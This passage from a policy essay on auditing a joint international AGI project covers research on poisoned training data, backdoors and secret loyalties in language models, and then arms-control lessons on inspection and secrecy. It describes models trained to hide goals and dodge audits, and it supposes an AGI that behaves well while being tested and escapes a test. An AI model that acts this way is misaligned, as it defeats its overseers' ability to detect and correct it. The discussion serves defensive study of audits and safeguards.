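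In models of every size tested, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a finished model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

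A model that produces gibberish on command is a nuisance but does not serve anyone's interests. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful backdoor in agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned the pretraining data and kept all later training clean. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued this command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts, compared with 13% for the smallest agent. The poisoned agents did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, so those tests would not have exposed the backdoor.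 But these agents had at most 4 billion parameters, and 0.1% of their training data was poisoned, a far larger share than 250 documents would be.

Filters can remove some poisoned documents. If a filter catches 99% of them, an attacker who needs 250 to get through has to plant 25,000. At 99.9%, the attacker has to plant 250,000, which a state with good AI writing tools could probably produce. Banerjee and Aarne did a similar calculation for a model with 5 trillion parameters and found that, even at 99.9%, the planted text would be only 0.00029% of the training data. Stricter filters also remove more good text.

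### A model loyal to one politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow secret loyalty. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. In these conversations, the model encouraged a harmful act when a user with extreme views was considering it and it would benefit a particular politician. The model refused when the user's views were not extreme or a different politician stood to benefit.

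All three models learned the loyalty. They encouraged the user in about 70% of new conversations with the right situation and politician, but in at most 2.5% of those with the wrong situation and at most 1% of those with another politician. Their behaviour in ordinary conversations hardly changed.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to expose the loyalty with five questioning techniques, collecting 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and level of questioner knowledge. No response revealed the loyalty unless the questioner knew the politician's name, even if they knew what kind of situation would activate it. When the questioner knew the name, between zero and 17% of responses revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and technique.

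Checking the training data worked better. In another experiment, the loyalty examples made up only about 3% of the data, and the model still showed the loyalty in 56% of suitable conversations. An AI reviewer read 100 random conversations from this data and gave three of them its highest concern rating. One of those three was poisoned. A random sample of 100 would contain about three poisoned conversations on average, so the reviewer probably rated some of them too low, but one confirmed case would be enough to start an investigation.

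The loyalty also took much more training than a simple backdoor. With the same model and method, Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to make a fixed phrase trigger a fixed reply. Souly and colleagues' result therefore doesn't mean that 250 documents could make an AGI loyal to a country.

These small models cannot show whether a broad loyalty is possible, because none of them made plans for the politician or looked for new ways to help him. An AGI might also recognise a test and behave well until it was over. On the other hand, Lamerton and Roger did not examine the models' weights, which might have revealed more. Their samples were also small, so a technique that found nothing in 30 responses from a model could still have a true detection rate of up to about 10% for that model.

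### What auditors found with more access

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes because it expected a higher score. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* points out that most outside auditors are in the fourth team's position. But one team's failure is weak evidence, and the experiment can't show whether the weights or the data helped more, because the successful teams had both.

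In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses every time.

The agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and did not examine the model's internal workings. Tools that examined those workings helped with some models but did worse overall. On the models hardest to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

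These results weaken the case for giving every member the weights, but they are not conclusive. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and it sometimes failed to use good evidence that its tools had found. It also had no access to the training data, which was useful in Lamerton and Roger's experiment and may have been decisive in the 2025 game.

Auditors could also compare a model before and after an update. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a program to summarise the change in the weights on one page, then had an AI read the page alongside a description of what the update was supposed to do. On tiny models with 270 million parameters, the AI caught 40 of 47 backdoored updates and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. At that false alarm rate, a project that updated its AGI every week would investigate about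 one clean update a year.

The method caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers often use to fine-tune models cheaply. Comparing the two versions' outputs on six ordinary tasks caught 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 updates. Nobody has to read the weights for this comparison, but someone has to run both versions. Bulut did not test either method against an attacker who knew about it.

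### The access an auditor needs

A member that wanted to be sure the AGI favoured no other member would ask for the weights, training data and code. If all nine founders received full access, each would have almost everything a thief could want.

A country can also use its access to the model to influence it. The Foundation for American Innovation raises this concern about the US government, whose executive branch both tests AI models and has great power over the companies that make them. The foundation wants Congress to set up an evaluator outside the executive's control. A joint project has no obvious equivalent, because every member has an interest in how the AGI behaves, and neutral outside experts would have to learn the same secrets.

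Part of this conflict has a technical solution. Auditors need to read the weights but not change them, and a computer system can give them read-only access. Auditors from several countries could work inside the weight enclave, use tools the founders had approved, and take out only a short report. This would protect the weights fairly well, but not the algorithmic secrets, which auditors could memorise. The auditors would also have to trust the enclave's computers, since a host that secretly controlled those computers could make every test falsely show no problems.

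The tests may also need to be secret. Forethought warns that attackers could have a very strong advantage if they can practise against an audit, and suggests that companies may have to restrict who knows the details. A company can limit them to a few trusted employees. But in a joint project any member might be the attacker, so Japan, for example, would not want to show its best tests to the United States. If Japan then announced that a secret test had shown the system was secretly loyal to the United States, the Americans could say the test was faulty, and the other members would have no way to tell who was right.

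### Records, approvals and repeated training

Forethought's strongest set of defences combines a tamper-proof record of all training data, audits of the finished model and a guarantee that nobody can swap the model for another. Forethought suspects that AI companies currently have only the audits. A complete record lets defenders search the data again years later with better tools. Banerjee and Aarne would also record where each item came from and every change made to it.

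A joint project could store a fingerprint of each part of the record in every member's capital. These short numbers would reveal almost nothing about the data, but they would change if anyone altered it. A member without permission to read another country's files could therefore check that nobody had rewritten them. An unaltered record could still contain harmful data. Banerjee and Aarne describe a recent attack in which poisoned examples looked innocent even to an AI reviewer that knew how the attack worked.

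Banerjee and Aarne also recommend that several people approve changes to training data, updates to the filters and the release of new models. A joint project could require these people to come from different countries. MacAskill's draft treaty would need an extra rule for this, because it gives the founders a say in the values the company may train into the AGI, but not in the many technical changes that put those values into practice.

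If each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a planted change, the chance that at least one notices it is 66% with three independent reviewers and 96% with nine. This advantage disappears if they all rely on the same AI to read the code. Each required approval also gives one more country the power to delay the work. The project might reasonably ask for two approvals on routine changes and six on a new release.

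A second team could also repeat some of the training. It would start from a saved copy of the unfinished weights, run the next steps with the recorded data and code, and compare the results with the original ones. A match would show that nobody had added unrecorded data during those steps. Inspectors could use the same method to check compliance with an agreement. If the team repeated a random 1% of the steps, it would have a 63% chance of detecting interference with 100 steps, but only a 1% chance if a single step had been changed.

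This is difficult because training rarely produces exactly the same numbers twice, and Banerjee and Aarne say that fully repeatable training needs more research. It could also require too much storage, since saving two terabytes of weights after each of 500,000 steps would take up a million terabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps would reduce that to 1,000 terabytes, but the second team would then have to repeat the steps in blocks of 1,000. Repeating the training would also reproduce the effects of any poison in the recorded data, so it can't replace a review of that data.

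Several proposals call for separate audit teams. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised internal auditors, a group that monitors risks without managing them, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. Forethought wants several independent groups to test the models, and security that works even against senior executives. A joint project could recruit these groups from member countries that distrust each other. A German team would search hard for signs that the system is loyal to the United States but might overlook loyalty to Germany, so no country's team should audit alone.

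Forethought also recommends putting rules in the model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave. For example, AI systems that do research should refuse to help insert secret loyalties. A joint project could use this document to ban loyalty to any country or person. The ban would not stop an attacker, but it would give auditors a clear standard, and they could report favouritism without first proving who caused it. The ban should cover favours that the user did not request or cannot see, but it would have to allow ordinary work for members. If Canada's government asked for help with its side of a fishing dispute, the AGI should help.

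### Do defenders have the advantage?

Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker must choose the poisoned material before the defenders examine the data and the finished model. The defenders can use methods that did not exist when the attacker acted. They can also prepare for particular suspects, since the likely beneficiaries of a secret loyalty in a joint project are a few dozen governments, political leaders and senior managers. There are far fewer of them than there are ways an AI might misbehave.

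Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that auditors could work through such a list. When auditors knew both the politician and the situation, their questions exposed the 7-billion-parameter model's loyalty in 18% of tests. With four other politicians' names in the same questions, the figure was between 4% and 8%. Testing 50 names in 200 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think searching every combination would be too expensive even for a fairly modest list, but a project that spends billions on training could afford this search. The project would find it harder to think of the right 200 situations than to pay for the tests.

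The defenders' advantage also depends on conditions that may not last. It shrinks if nobody has recorded the data or if the attacker has already seen the tests. Each regular update gives the attacker another chance and may leave the defenders only a few days to check the result. The defenders will rely on AI for much of this checking, so someone who had subverted that AI could hide a loyalty in the next model.

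One safeguard is to buy models from several developers and have the models check each other's work, as Banerjee and Aarne suggest for the US government. This works only if the attacker hasn't reached every developer. A joint project with a monopoly on advanced AI would have no equally capable outside model to check its own. It could train a second AGI with a separate team and separate data, but this might nearly double training costs.

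The risk of discovery might not deter the culprit either. If the founders of an "Intelsat for AGI" discovered that the system was secretly loyal to the United States, they would have to confront the project's largest shareholder.

### Agreed values and hidden ones

Every useful model has some values, because its developers must decide which requests it should refuse and how it should handle disputed subjects. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes open loyalties, such as those written into a model specification, from secret ones. Governments, customers and the public may be able to challenge an open loyalty, but a secret one is designed to go unnoticed.

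The same behaviour can therefore be policy in one model and subversion in another. In one of Bulut's tests, the AI reviewer read a description that presented the change made by the backdoor as intended. The reviewer then flagged only 1 of the 47 updates, although the weights were the same as before. Similarly, an engineer who trained the AGI to favour democratic governments would be following instructions if the members had openly agreed to this, but subverting the AGI if they had not.

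Members could still disagree about whether a value had been properly disclosed. The nine founders might approve a rule in a confidential annex and then sell access to the system to countries that had never seen the rule. Those countries could fairly call it a secret loyalty. A majority could also openly approve a rule that favoured its own side, which would not be subversion, though the outvoted members might see little difference.

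They would also disagree about what counts as neutral. Banerjee and Aarne note that different groups have incompatible ideas of political balance, which leaves developers without an agreed target. If China joined the project, an answer about Taiwan that seemed balanced in Washington might look like American propaganda in Beijing.

Some favouritism may not be deliberate. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The company said it had not intended this. A joint project's AGI might lean towards American views because so much of its training data was in English, and the other members could not tell from its answers whether anyone had planned it. If the training record showed that they had all approved the data, they could vote to change it. If it showed that someone had added data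 without approval, they would need to investigate.

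## What do oversight and inspection give away?

The access needed to rule out a secret loyalty would also help a thief, or a member that planned to leave the joint project and build its own AGI. Political scientists call this the transparency-security trade-off, in which access that proves compliance can also reveal information that harms the inspected party.

Outsiders currently get little access to AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and products. Developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of deeper assessments. The paper concludes that meaningful assurance requires independent access to non-public information. A joint project would have to decide who gets that access and through which transparency channels (the routes by which members, inspectors or the public learn about the project).

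### Seven channels

| Channel | What it can prove | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Board reports | Whether the project kept to its budget and rules | Delays, disputes and plans |
| Test results | What the model did under test conditions | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards |
| Logs | Which programs ran, when and for whom | The pace of research and members' interests |
| Code review | Whether the code does what the project claims | Algorithmic secrets and exploitable flaws |
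| Site visits | Whether the declared chips and barriers exist | Capacity, layout and guards' routines |
| Incident notices | That something failed and somebody responded | Weaknesses that others could still exploit |
| Publications | Whether a method works, since outsiders can test it | The method itself |

Board reports contain the least detail but have many readers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, sends confidential reports to its member states. In June 2026 journalists from the news agency AFP saw one about Iran, according to SpaceWar's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*. Iran vowed legal action over the leak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. A joint project should expect its own board reports to reach the press eventually. Members would also have to trust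 whoever wrote the reports, which in MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would often be the American contractor.

Explaining how the AGI was tested can also show others how to improve their own models. A report that the AGI failed to design a nerve agent is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough, so members will ask what methods they used. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve the model. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival can also use a good test of a dangerous ability to measure its progress in developing that ability.

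Even checking a single answer can expose private data. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a published conclusion based on medical records. An ordinary reviewer could confirm the conclusion only by reading the records.

Logs can reveal how members use the system. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving how an AI service produced its answers, lists what services like OpenAI's and Anthropic's already return to each user, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning and how much of the request the system had already stored. The design deliberately leaves out a running count of all requests. If a joint project numbered its answers, a member that received number 12,000 in the morning and 52,000 in the evening would know that members had asked about 40,000 questions in between. A sudden rise before a summit would reveal something about the other governments'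 activity.

Logs alone also would not prove that an operator had followed the rules. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic of an AI data centre, but describes the result as raw evidence. Inspectors would still have to show that the computation matched what the operator had declared, and that the rules allowed it.

Code review gives away the most. A reviewer has to understand a training program to tell whether it rewards the wrong behaviour, and can then remember the method. The project could divide the code among reviewers from several countries so that none saw all of it. However, an attacker could then hide a change in how two parts interact, where neither reviewer would notice it.

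Bucknall and colleagues point out that an inspector sent to a data centre to count chips may also learn which security systems protect the building. Incident notices create a similar problem, because a useful notice describes the break-in method. The project could tell members at once that an incident had happened and how serious it was, then explain how the intruder got in after fixing the flaw. It would need a deadline for that explanation, or the operator could postpone it indefinitely.

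Publications get the widest scrutiny, and nobody can take them back. For the other channels, members would need to agree on what counts as a leak. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) strictly defines a leak as any unauthorised access, public or not. By that definition, a French engineer who read a Japanese ministry's questions without permission would have caused a leak, even if he told nobody.

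### A minimum and a maximum for monitoring

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modeled the trade-off mathematically. State A wants to be sure that state B is not secretly arming. The two states bargain over a disputed issue in repeated rounds, and in each round B can try to build a new weapon. If B succeeds, everyone finds out immediately. If B fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ (tau), which rises as B opens itself to monitoring.

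| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value today of one unit received next round | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds in one round | 0.2 |
| *k* | Cost to B of an attempt | 0.1 |
| *S* | Joint gain from a deal, compared with the outcome if it collapses | 1 |
| *G* | B's gain from a new weapon, compared with being punished | 5 |

B will keep to a deal if cheating costs it at least as much as it expects to gain:

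δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ*G*.

The left side is the reward that B expects to lose by cheating. B loses it if the attempt succeeds and becomes public, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The right side is the expected benefit of the weapon minus the cost of trying. (Coe and Vaynman write *G* as the difference between two values.)

With the example numbers, the left side is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ), or 0.18 + 0.72τ. The right side is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 5, or 0.8. So τ must be at least 0.62 ÷ 0.72, which means A has to detect about 86% of failed attempts for the threat of punishment to work. These numbers are invented, but changing them shows which of them matter most.

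| Change to the example | Detection needed |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| The chance of success falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 32% |
| The gain from the weapon falls from 5 to 4 | 61% |
| The joint gain from a deal rises from 1 to 2 | 31% |

This calculation treats the consequences of a collapsed deal as fixed. In the full model they can change with τ, because A may use what it learned from monitoring to punish B more effectively. This possibility also sets a maximum, given by a second condition:

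1 + δ*W*_A(τ) − *k* + δ[λ*W*_B + (1 − λ)*V*_B] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

*W*_A(τ) is what A can expect from a war or arms race after monitoring B at level τ. *W*_B is what B can expect from a war or arms race once it has its new weapon, and *V*_B is what B can expect if the deal has ended and its attempt to arm has failed. The right side is everything the two states have to divide over time, which is 10 in this example. The left side combines what A could get by exploiting its knowledge with what B could get by shutting out the inspectors and arming. If the left side is more than 10, no division can satisfy both states. More monitoring raises *W*_A(τ), so at some level the condition fails.

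Suppose B can safely allow monitoring up to τ = 0.95. Any level between 0.86 and 0.95 then deters cheating without revealing too much to A. But if the safe maximum is 0.70, no level does both, and the two states will not make a deal even though both would be better off with one.

Sometimes a state can detect cheating well enough without the other side's help. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and the powers did not agree to any. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Outsiders can similarly see a large AI data centre being built, but they can't see which values engineers are training into a model there.

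### Iraq's inspectors and American intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created UNSCOM, a commission to help rid Iraq of its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman think it did so mainly because Saddam Hussein feared for his life.

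The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. Inspectors needed to enter his palaces because they were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived there, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Most senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

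From 1996, UNSCOM used listening equipment inside Iraq to find out whether officials were moving banned material ahead of the inspectors. This required help from friendly governments. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, wrote in a collection published by the Carnegie Endowment that there were clumsy efforts to use the system for "extracurricular" purposes. These efforts damaged UNSCOM's credibility and, in his view, gained the culprit nothing of value.

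In January 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan believed he had convincing evidence that inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop. The Institute for Public Accuracy quotes both this report and a firm denial by Richard Butler, Ekeus's successor. Joseph Cirincione wrote in the Carnegie collection that UNSCOM eventually lost the Security Council's support because of its close relationship with Washington and its reported role in espionage.

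Fear of espionage explains Iraq's obstruction of inspections in the 1990s better than it explains the 2003 war. Coe and Vaynman overstate its role when they argue that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 with the right to enter the palaces and found no stocks of chemical or biological weapons, but the United States invaded four months later. Iraq may also have doubted that any amount of cooperation would end the sanctions.

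The same suspicion still affects inspections. In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies (Prensa Latina, *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries*, 2026). A year earlier, Grossi had accused Iran of obtaining and studying secret agency documents (Shafaq News, *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust*, 2025).

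### An X-ray machine at a Soviet missile factory

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not count them reliably, and each side needed inspectors on the other's territory. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections of any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

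The final Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was much narrower. Each side could permanently watch the gate of one factory in the other country. The Americans monitored a Soviet plant in Votkinsk, east of Moscow, which still made missiles that the treaty allowed. A history published by the Federation of American Scientists describes their main tool, an X-ray system called CargoScan. Inspectors used it to scan railway cars leaving the factory and check whether the missile inside was of the banned type. Negotiators had wanted a sensor that could identify banned missiles without exposing the technical details of the permitted ones.

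The inspectors' movements were also restricted. About 30 Americans lived on roughly 2.5 acres beside the factory. They had to ask permission 24 hours before leaving, were often refused, and always had an escort.

In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about CargoScan, including how the Americans stored its magnetic tapes. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that in March a missile stayed in a building at the gate for more than a week while the two governments argued. The Soviets then sent out that missile and two more without X-rays, and US Secretary of State James Baker protested. Experts from both sides spent five days at the site and agreed on new procedures that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the check. The system was working by the end of March.

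The treaty succeeded despite leaks. Michael Krepon, a verification expert, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Arms Pact May Open Spy Door* that there was "obviously a possibility" that inspectors would collect unrelated intelligence. Both governments had decided that the benefits outweighed this risk. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that after a year the Americans had carried out 245 inspection missions and the Soviets 97. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* records that both sides had destroyed all their declared missiles by the end of May 1991.

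Under the treaty, inspectors had to answer a simple question about a large object at a single gate. Determining whether an AGI has a secret loyalty is much harder, and nobody has a machine that can give a yes-or-no result. The dispute over the tapes is a closer parallel, because members of a joint project would also want to know what inspectors kept and where.

### Inspecting something the members own together

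Coe and Vaynman's model describes two rivals that each control their own forces. It fits a joint project's relations with a country outside it, such as China if it had not joined, but several things would be different inside the project.

Members would have a right to some of the secrets. If the treaty entitled every founder to see the AGI's training methods, showing them to a founder would not be a leak. But each government would still have secrets of its own, including its questions to the AGI and the defences of its data centres.

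Members would also worry less about an invasion than about a partner learning enough to leave and build its own AGI, as Britain built its own bomb after working on the Manhattan Project. How much each member could safely learn would depend on what it could do alone. New Zealand could read every line of code and still lack the chips to use it. The United States could do the most with the information, but as operator it would already know nearly all of it. The members that most needed inspections would therefore be least able to exploit what they learned, which makes the trade-off milder than it was between the superpowers. The main danger is that a country with more chips might get the code from a member like New Zealand.

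Members could also combine their efforts. If each of the eight smaller founders had an independent 25% chance of noticing that the United States was breaking the rules, there would be a 90% chance that at least one would notice. That is above the 86% needed in the earlier example, even though no founder would have seen much. One could inspect the training data, another the logs and a third the finished model. The calculation fails if all eight rely on the same information from the operator, or if some keep quiet to protect their relations with Washington.

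Punishing cheating would be harder than in the model, where A responds with war, sanctions or its own weapons programme. The founders could withdraw money or refuse to unlock the weights, but either would also deprive them of the AGI. That makes the threat less convincing, so members might need better detection to compensate.

### Harmless data and better analysis

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that progress in AI will make the trade-off worse. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare all large AI training runs in advance. Inspectors would receive only limited records of how each side used its chips.

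Even such records could reveal a lot to someone with good analytical tools. Suppose a data centre sent one signed message a day, stating only whether a large training run was in progress. A year of messages would show when each run began, how long it lasted and whether it had stopped unexpectedly. Daley notes that an analyst could combine records like these with satellite images, power use, job advertisements and research papers to work out a laboratory's schedule. An inspected country also has to consider what future AI systems might learn from the data it hands over today.

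Better monitoring tools can make an agreement less likely, through a feedback loop that Daley describes. A country that fears these inferences releases less data, so the other side becomes less certain that it is complying. Better analysis recovers some of that certainty but increases the fear of what else the data might reveal. Politicians who dislike the agreement can treat any remaining doubt as proof that it cannot work, and demand more intrusive inspections.

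Demands for inspection may have no technical basis. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. Members of a joint project would probably argue about the number of audits in much the same way.

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore secrets they come across. It should also let the inspected party check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He wants experts to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask many questions or combine the answers with other data. Building such filters is mostly a technical matter, and Daley says it is still conjecture whether they can work against a determined state.

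The idea builds on Jane Vaynman's article *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, which calls for "demonstrable control" over the information a monitoring tool collects. A camera, for example, must have a low resolution that the inspected country can confirm. Vaynman's conclusion is more mixed than Daley's, because new technology can also help states monitor one another from a distance, and agreements that need no inspectors avoid the trade-off.

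Daley's loop is plausible but has not been observed, because no agreement of this kind exists. The same analytical tools could help the inspected side find and remove revealing details before it releases its data. But that side can only guard against inferences it anticipates, and it cannot take the data back if a later system draws a new inference from it.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more optimistic in *The Manhattan Trap* about an agreement against developing superintelligence. They expect the data centres needed to develop it to be easy to distinguish from ordinary ones, and suggest keeping those data centres separate from the computers that run military AI. Inspectors could then visit the training site without seeing military work. The same separation would be sensible for a joint project, although members might resent paying for separate buildings.

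They also argue that monitoring could work even if it were far from perfect, because both sides would gain enormously from avoiding such a dangerous race. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger joint gain lowers the required detection rate. But superintelligence would also increase the reward for cheating. If both the joint gain and that reward rose by half in the earlier example, the required rate would rise from 86% to 91%. The argument for imperfect monitoring therefore depends on states fearing a race more than they want to win it.

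### Research that rivals can share

The designs for a joint project would leave out some countries, but its members might still want to work with those countries on safety. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union how its early nuclear weapon locks (permissive action links) worked, because it wanted Soviet weapons to have good locks too. Bucknall and colleagues note that these locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons designs.

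"In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?" identifies four risks of sharing AI safety research. Sharing could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage. The first two risks arise because safety and usefulness often improve together. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it both better behaved and more useful.

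Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four risks to four areas of research. They consider two of these areas comparatively safe: methods for verifying claims about AI, and written standards and procedures. Verification research can often focus on facts both sides already know. Standards mostly record existing knowledge, though countries may try to write them in their own favour. Countries could agree on how to protect model weights in general while keeping their own defences secret.

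Bucknall and colleagues see more difficulty with shared infrastructure and joint testing than with areas such as verification. A shared computing cluster could train dangerous models as well as safe ones, and a partner might put a backdoor in it. Tests of a model's hacking ability could reveal weak points in a country's networks, while tests for false or biased answers usually would not. Sabotage is a risk even in the safer areas, since a partner could hide a flaw in a verification tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools publicly and paying people to find flaws.

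These are expert judgements about broad categories, so they cannot settle individual cases. The division is still useful for a joint project, which could publish its verification tools and incident definitions, test for bias with almost anyone, and limit tests for biological or cyber weapons to a few cleared people. When sorting its work this way, the project should consider what a particular partner could do with the results. For example, a method that makes training 10% cheaper would save the most money for the partner that does the most training.

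### The dangers of secrecy

Secrecy can also make an AGI more dangerous. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that by default only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the first AGI was safe. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. These leaders and officials would be under pressure to finish quickly and could use the system to gain power over everyone else. Katzke and Futerman warn that a project run quickly, secretly and without public input would be unaccountable, even in a democracy.

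The essay's author once thought openness would intensify the race, but now expects rivals to race and spy anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its secrets from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. The author would keep the weights secret but publish the system's test scores and a safety case, a document explaining why the developers believe the system is safe. Employees could criticise this document publicly without asking permission. At least ten thousand outside researchers could also question the company's internal models under close monitoring.

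The Manhattan Project supports only part of this argument. Knowing that a project exists is very different from knowing how to copy it, and the Soviet Union needed Fuchs and others to provide the details. A good spy service would learn little from published test scores and a safety case, but a great deal from published training methods. A joint project could therefore be fairly open about what its AGI can do and how it has failed, while keeping secret how to build one.

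Giving outside researchers access would take bandwidth from the members. A data centre that sent out only 10 kilobytes a second could give ten thousand researchers about 21,600 tokens each per day, or roughly 16,000 words. This is enough for serious research, but it would use the whole connection. Raising the limit would leave capacity for the members, but it would also let a thief copy the weights faster.

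A joint project would have an advantage in oversight over a national one because officials from several countries would know about it. However, those officials might all want to hide the same bad news. If the AGI escaped from a test and the project covered it up, each government might stay silent to avoid losing its investment. Legislators, independent scientists and the public would have less reason to protect the project, so reports should go to them as well as to the governments on its board.

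Publicity is also useful only if somebody can act on it. One reader of the essay objected that telling the US president about an AGI might move power from the company to the president. In MacAskill's plan, the other founders would have kill switches and key shares, so a warning could lead them to stop the system. But they would be reluctant to do this without good evidence, most of which the operator would control.

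A dishonest operator could use the need to protect secrets as an easy excuse to refuse an inspection. If the United States had secretly altered the AGI, it could claim that the visit would expose American military secrets. An honest operator with real secrets might give the same reason, just as Iraq's obstruction looked the same whether it was hiding weapons or protecting Saddam. The members should therefore agree, before training begins, which inspections the operator can never refuse, and keep unrelated military work out of the buildings to be inspected.

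## Can compliance be checked without revealing the secrets?

If an inspection revealed no secrets, an operator could hardly use secrecy as an excuse to refuse it. Nuclear weapons experts have been trying to design such inspections for decades. Before a country gets credit for dismantling a warhead, inspectors want to confirm that it is real, but no country will let foreigners see inside the warhead.

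### Checking a warhead without seeing it

One solution is an information barrier, a device that examines a secret object and shows inspectors only whether it passes or fails. To check a nuclear warhead, a detector and computer inside a sealed box measure its radiation and compare the result with a template recorded from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) lists three goals for such a check: to confirm genuine warheads, to catch deliberate fakes and to avoid collecting sensitive information.

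Both the host country and the inspectors have to trust the box. A box built by the host might have a hidden switch that turns the light green for an empty casing, while one built by the inspectors might store the measurements for them to take home. The two sides can build a batch of boxes together, then randomly pick one to use and others to take apart. But the host will not let inspectors take apart the box they used, because it may still hold secrets.

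The electronics also have to be very simple. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya notes that arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival countries can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely minimal chips. One known attack changes only the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect it.

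In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check warheads in which no device holds the secret measurement. It was based on the zero-knowledge proof, a way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Neutrons would pass through the warhead and hit an array of simple detectors behind it. The pattern of hits would normally reveal the design, so the host would secretly add hits to each detector beforehand, chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same agreed total.

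| Detector | Hits added beforehand | Hits through a genuine warhead | Total | Total if a fake lets through 400 and 300 |
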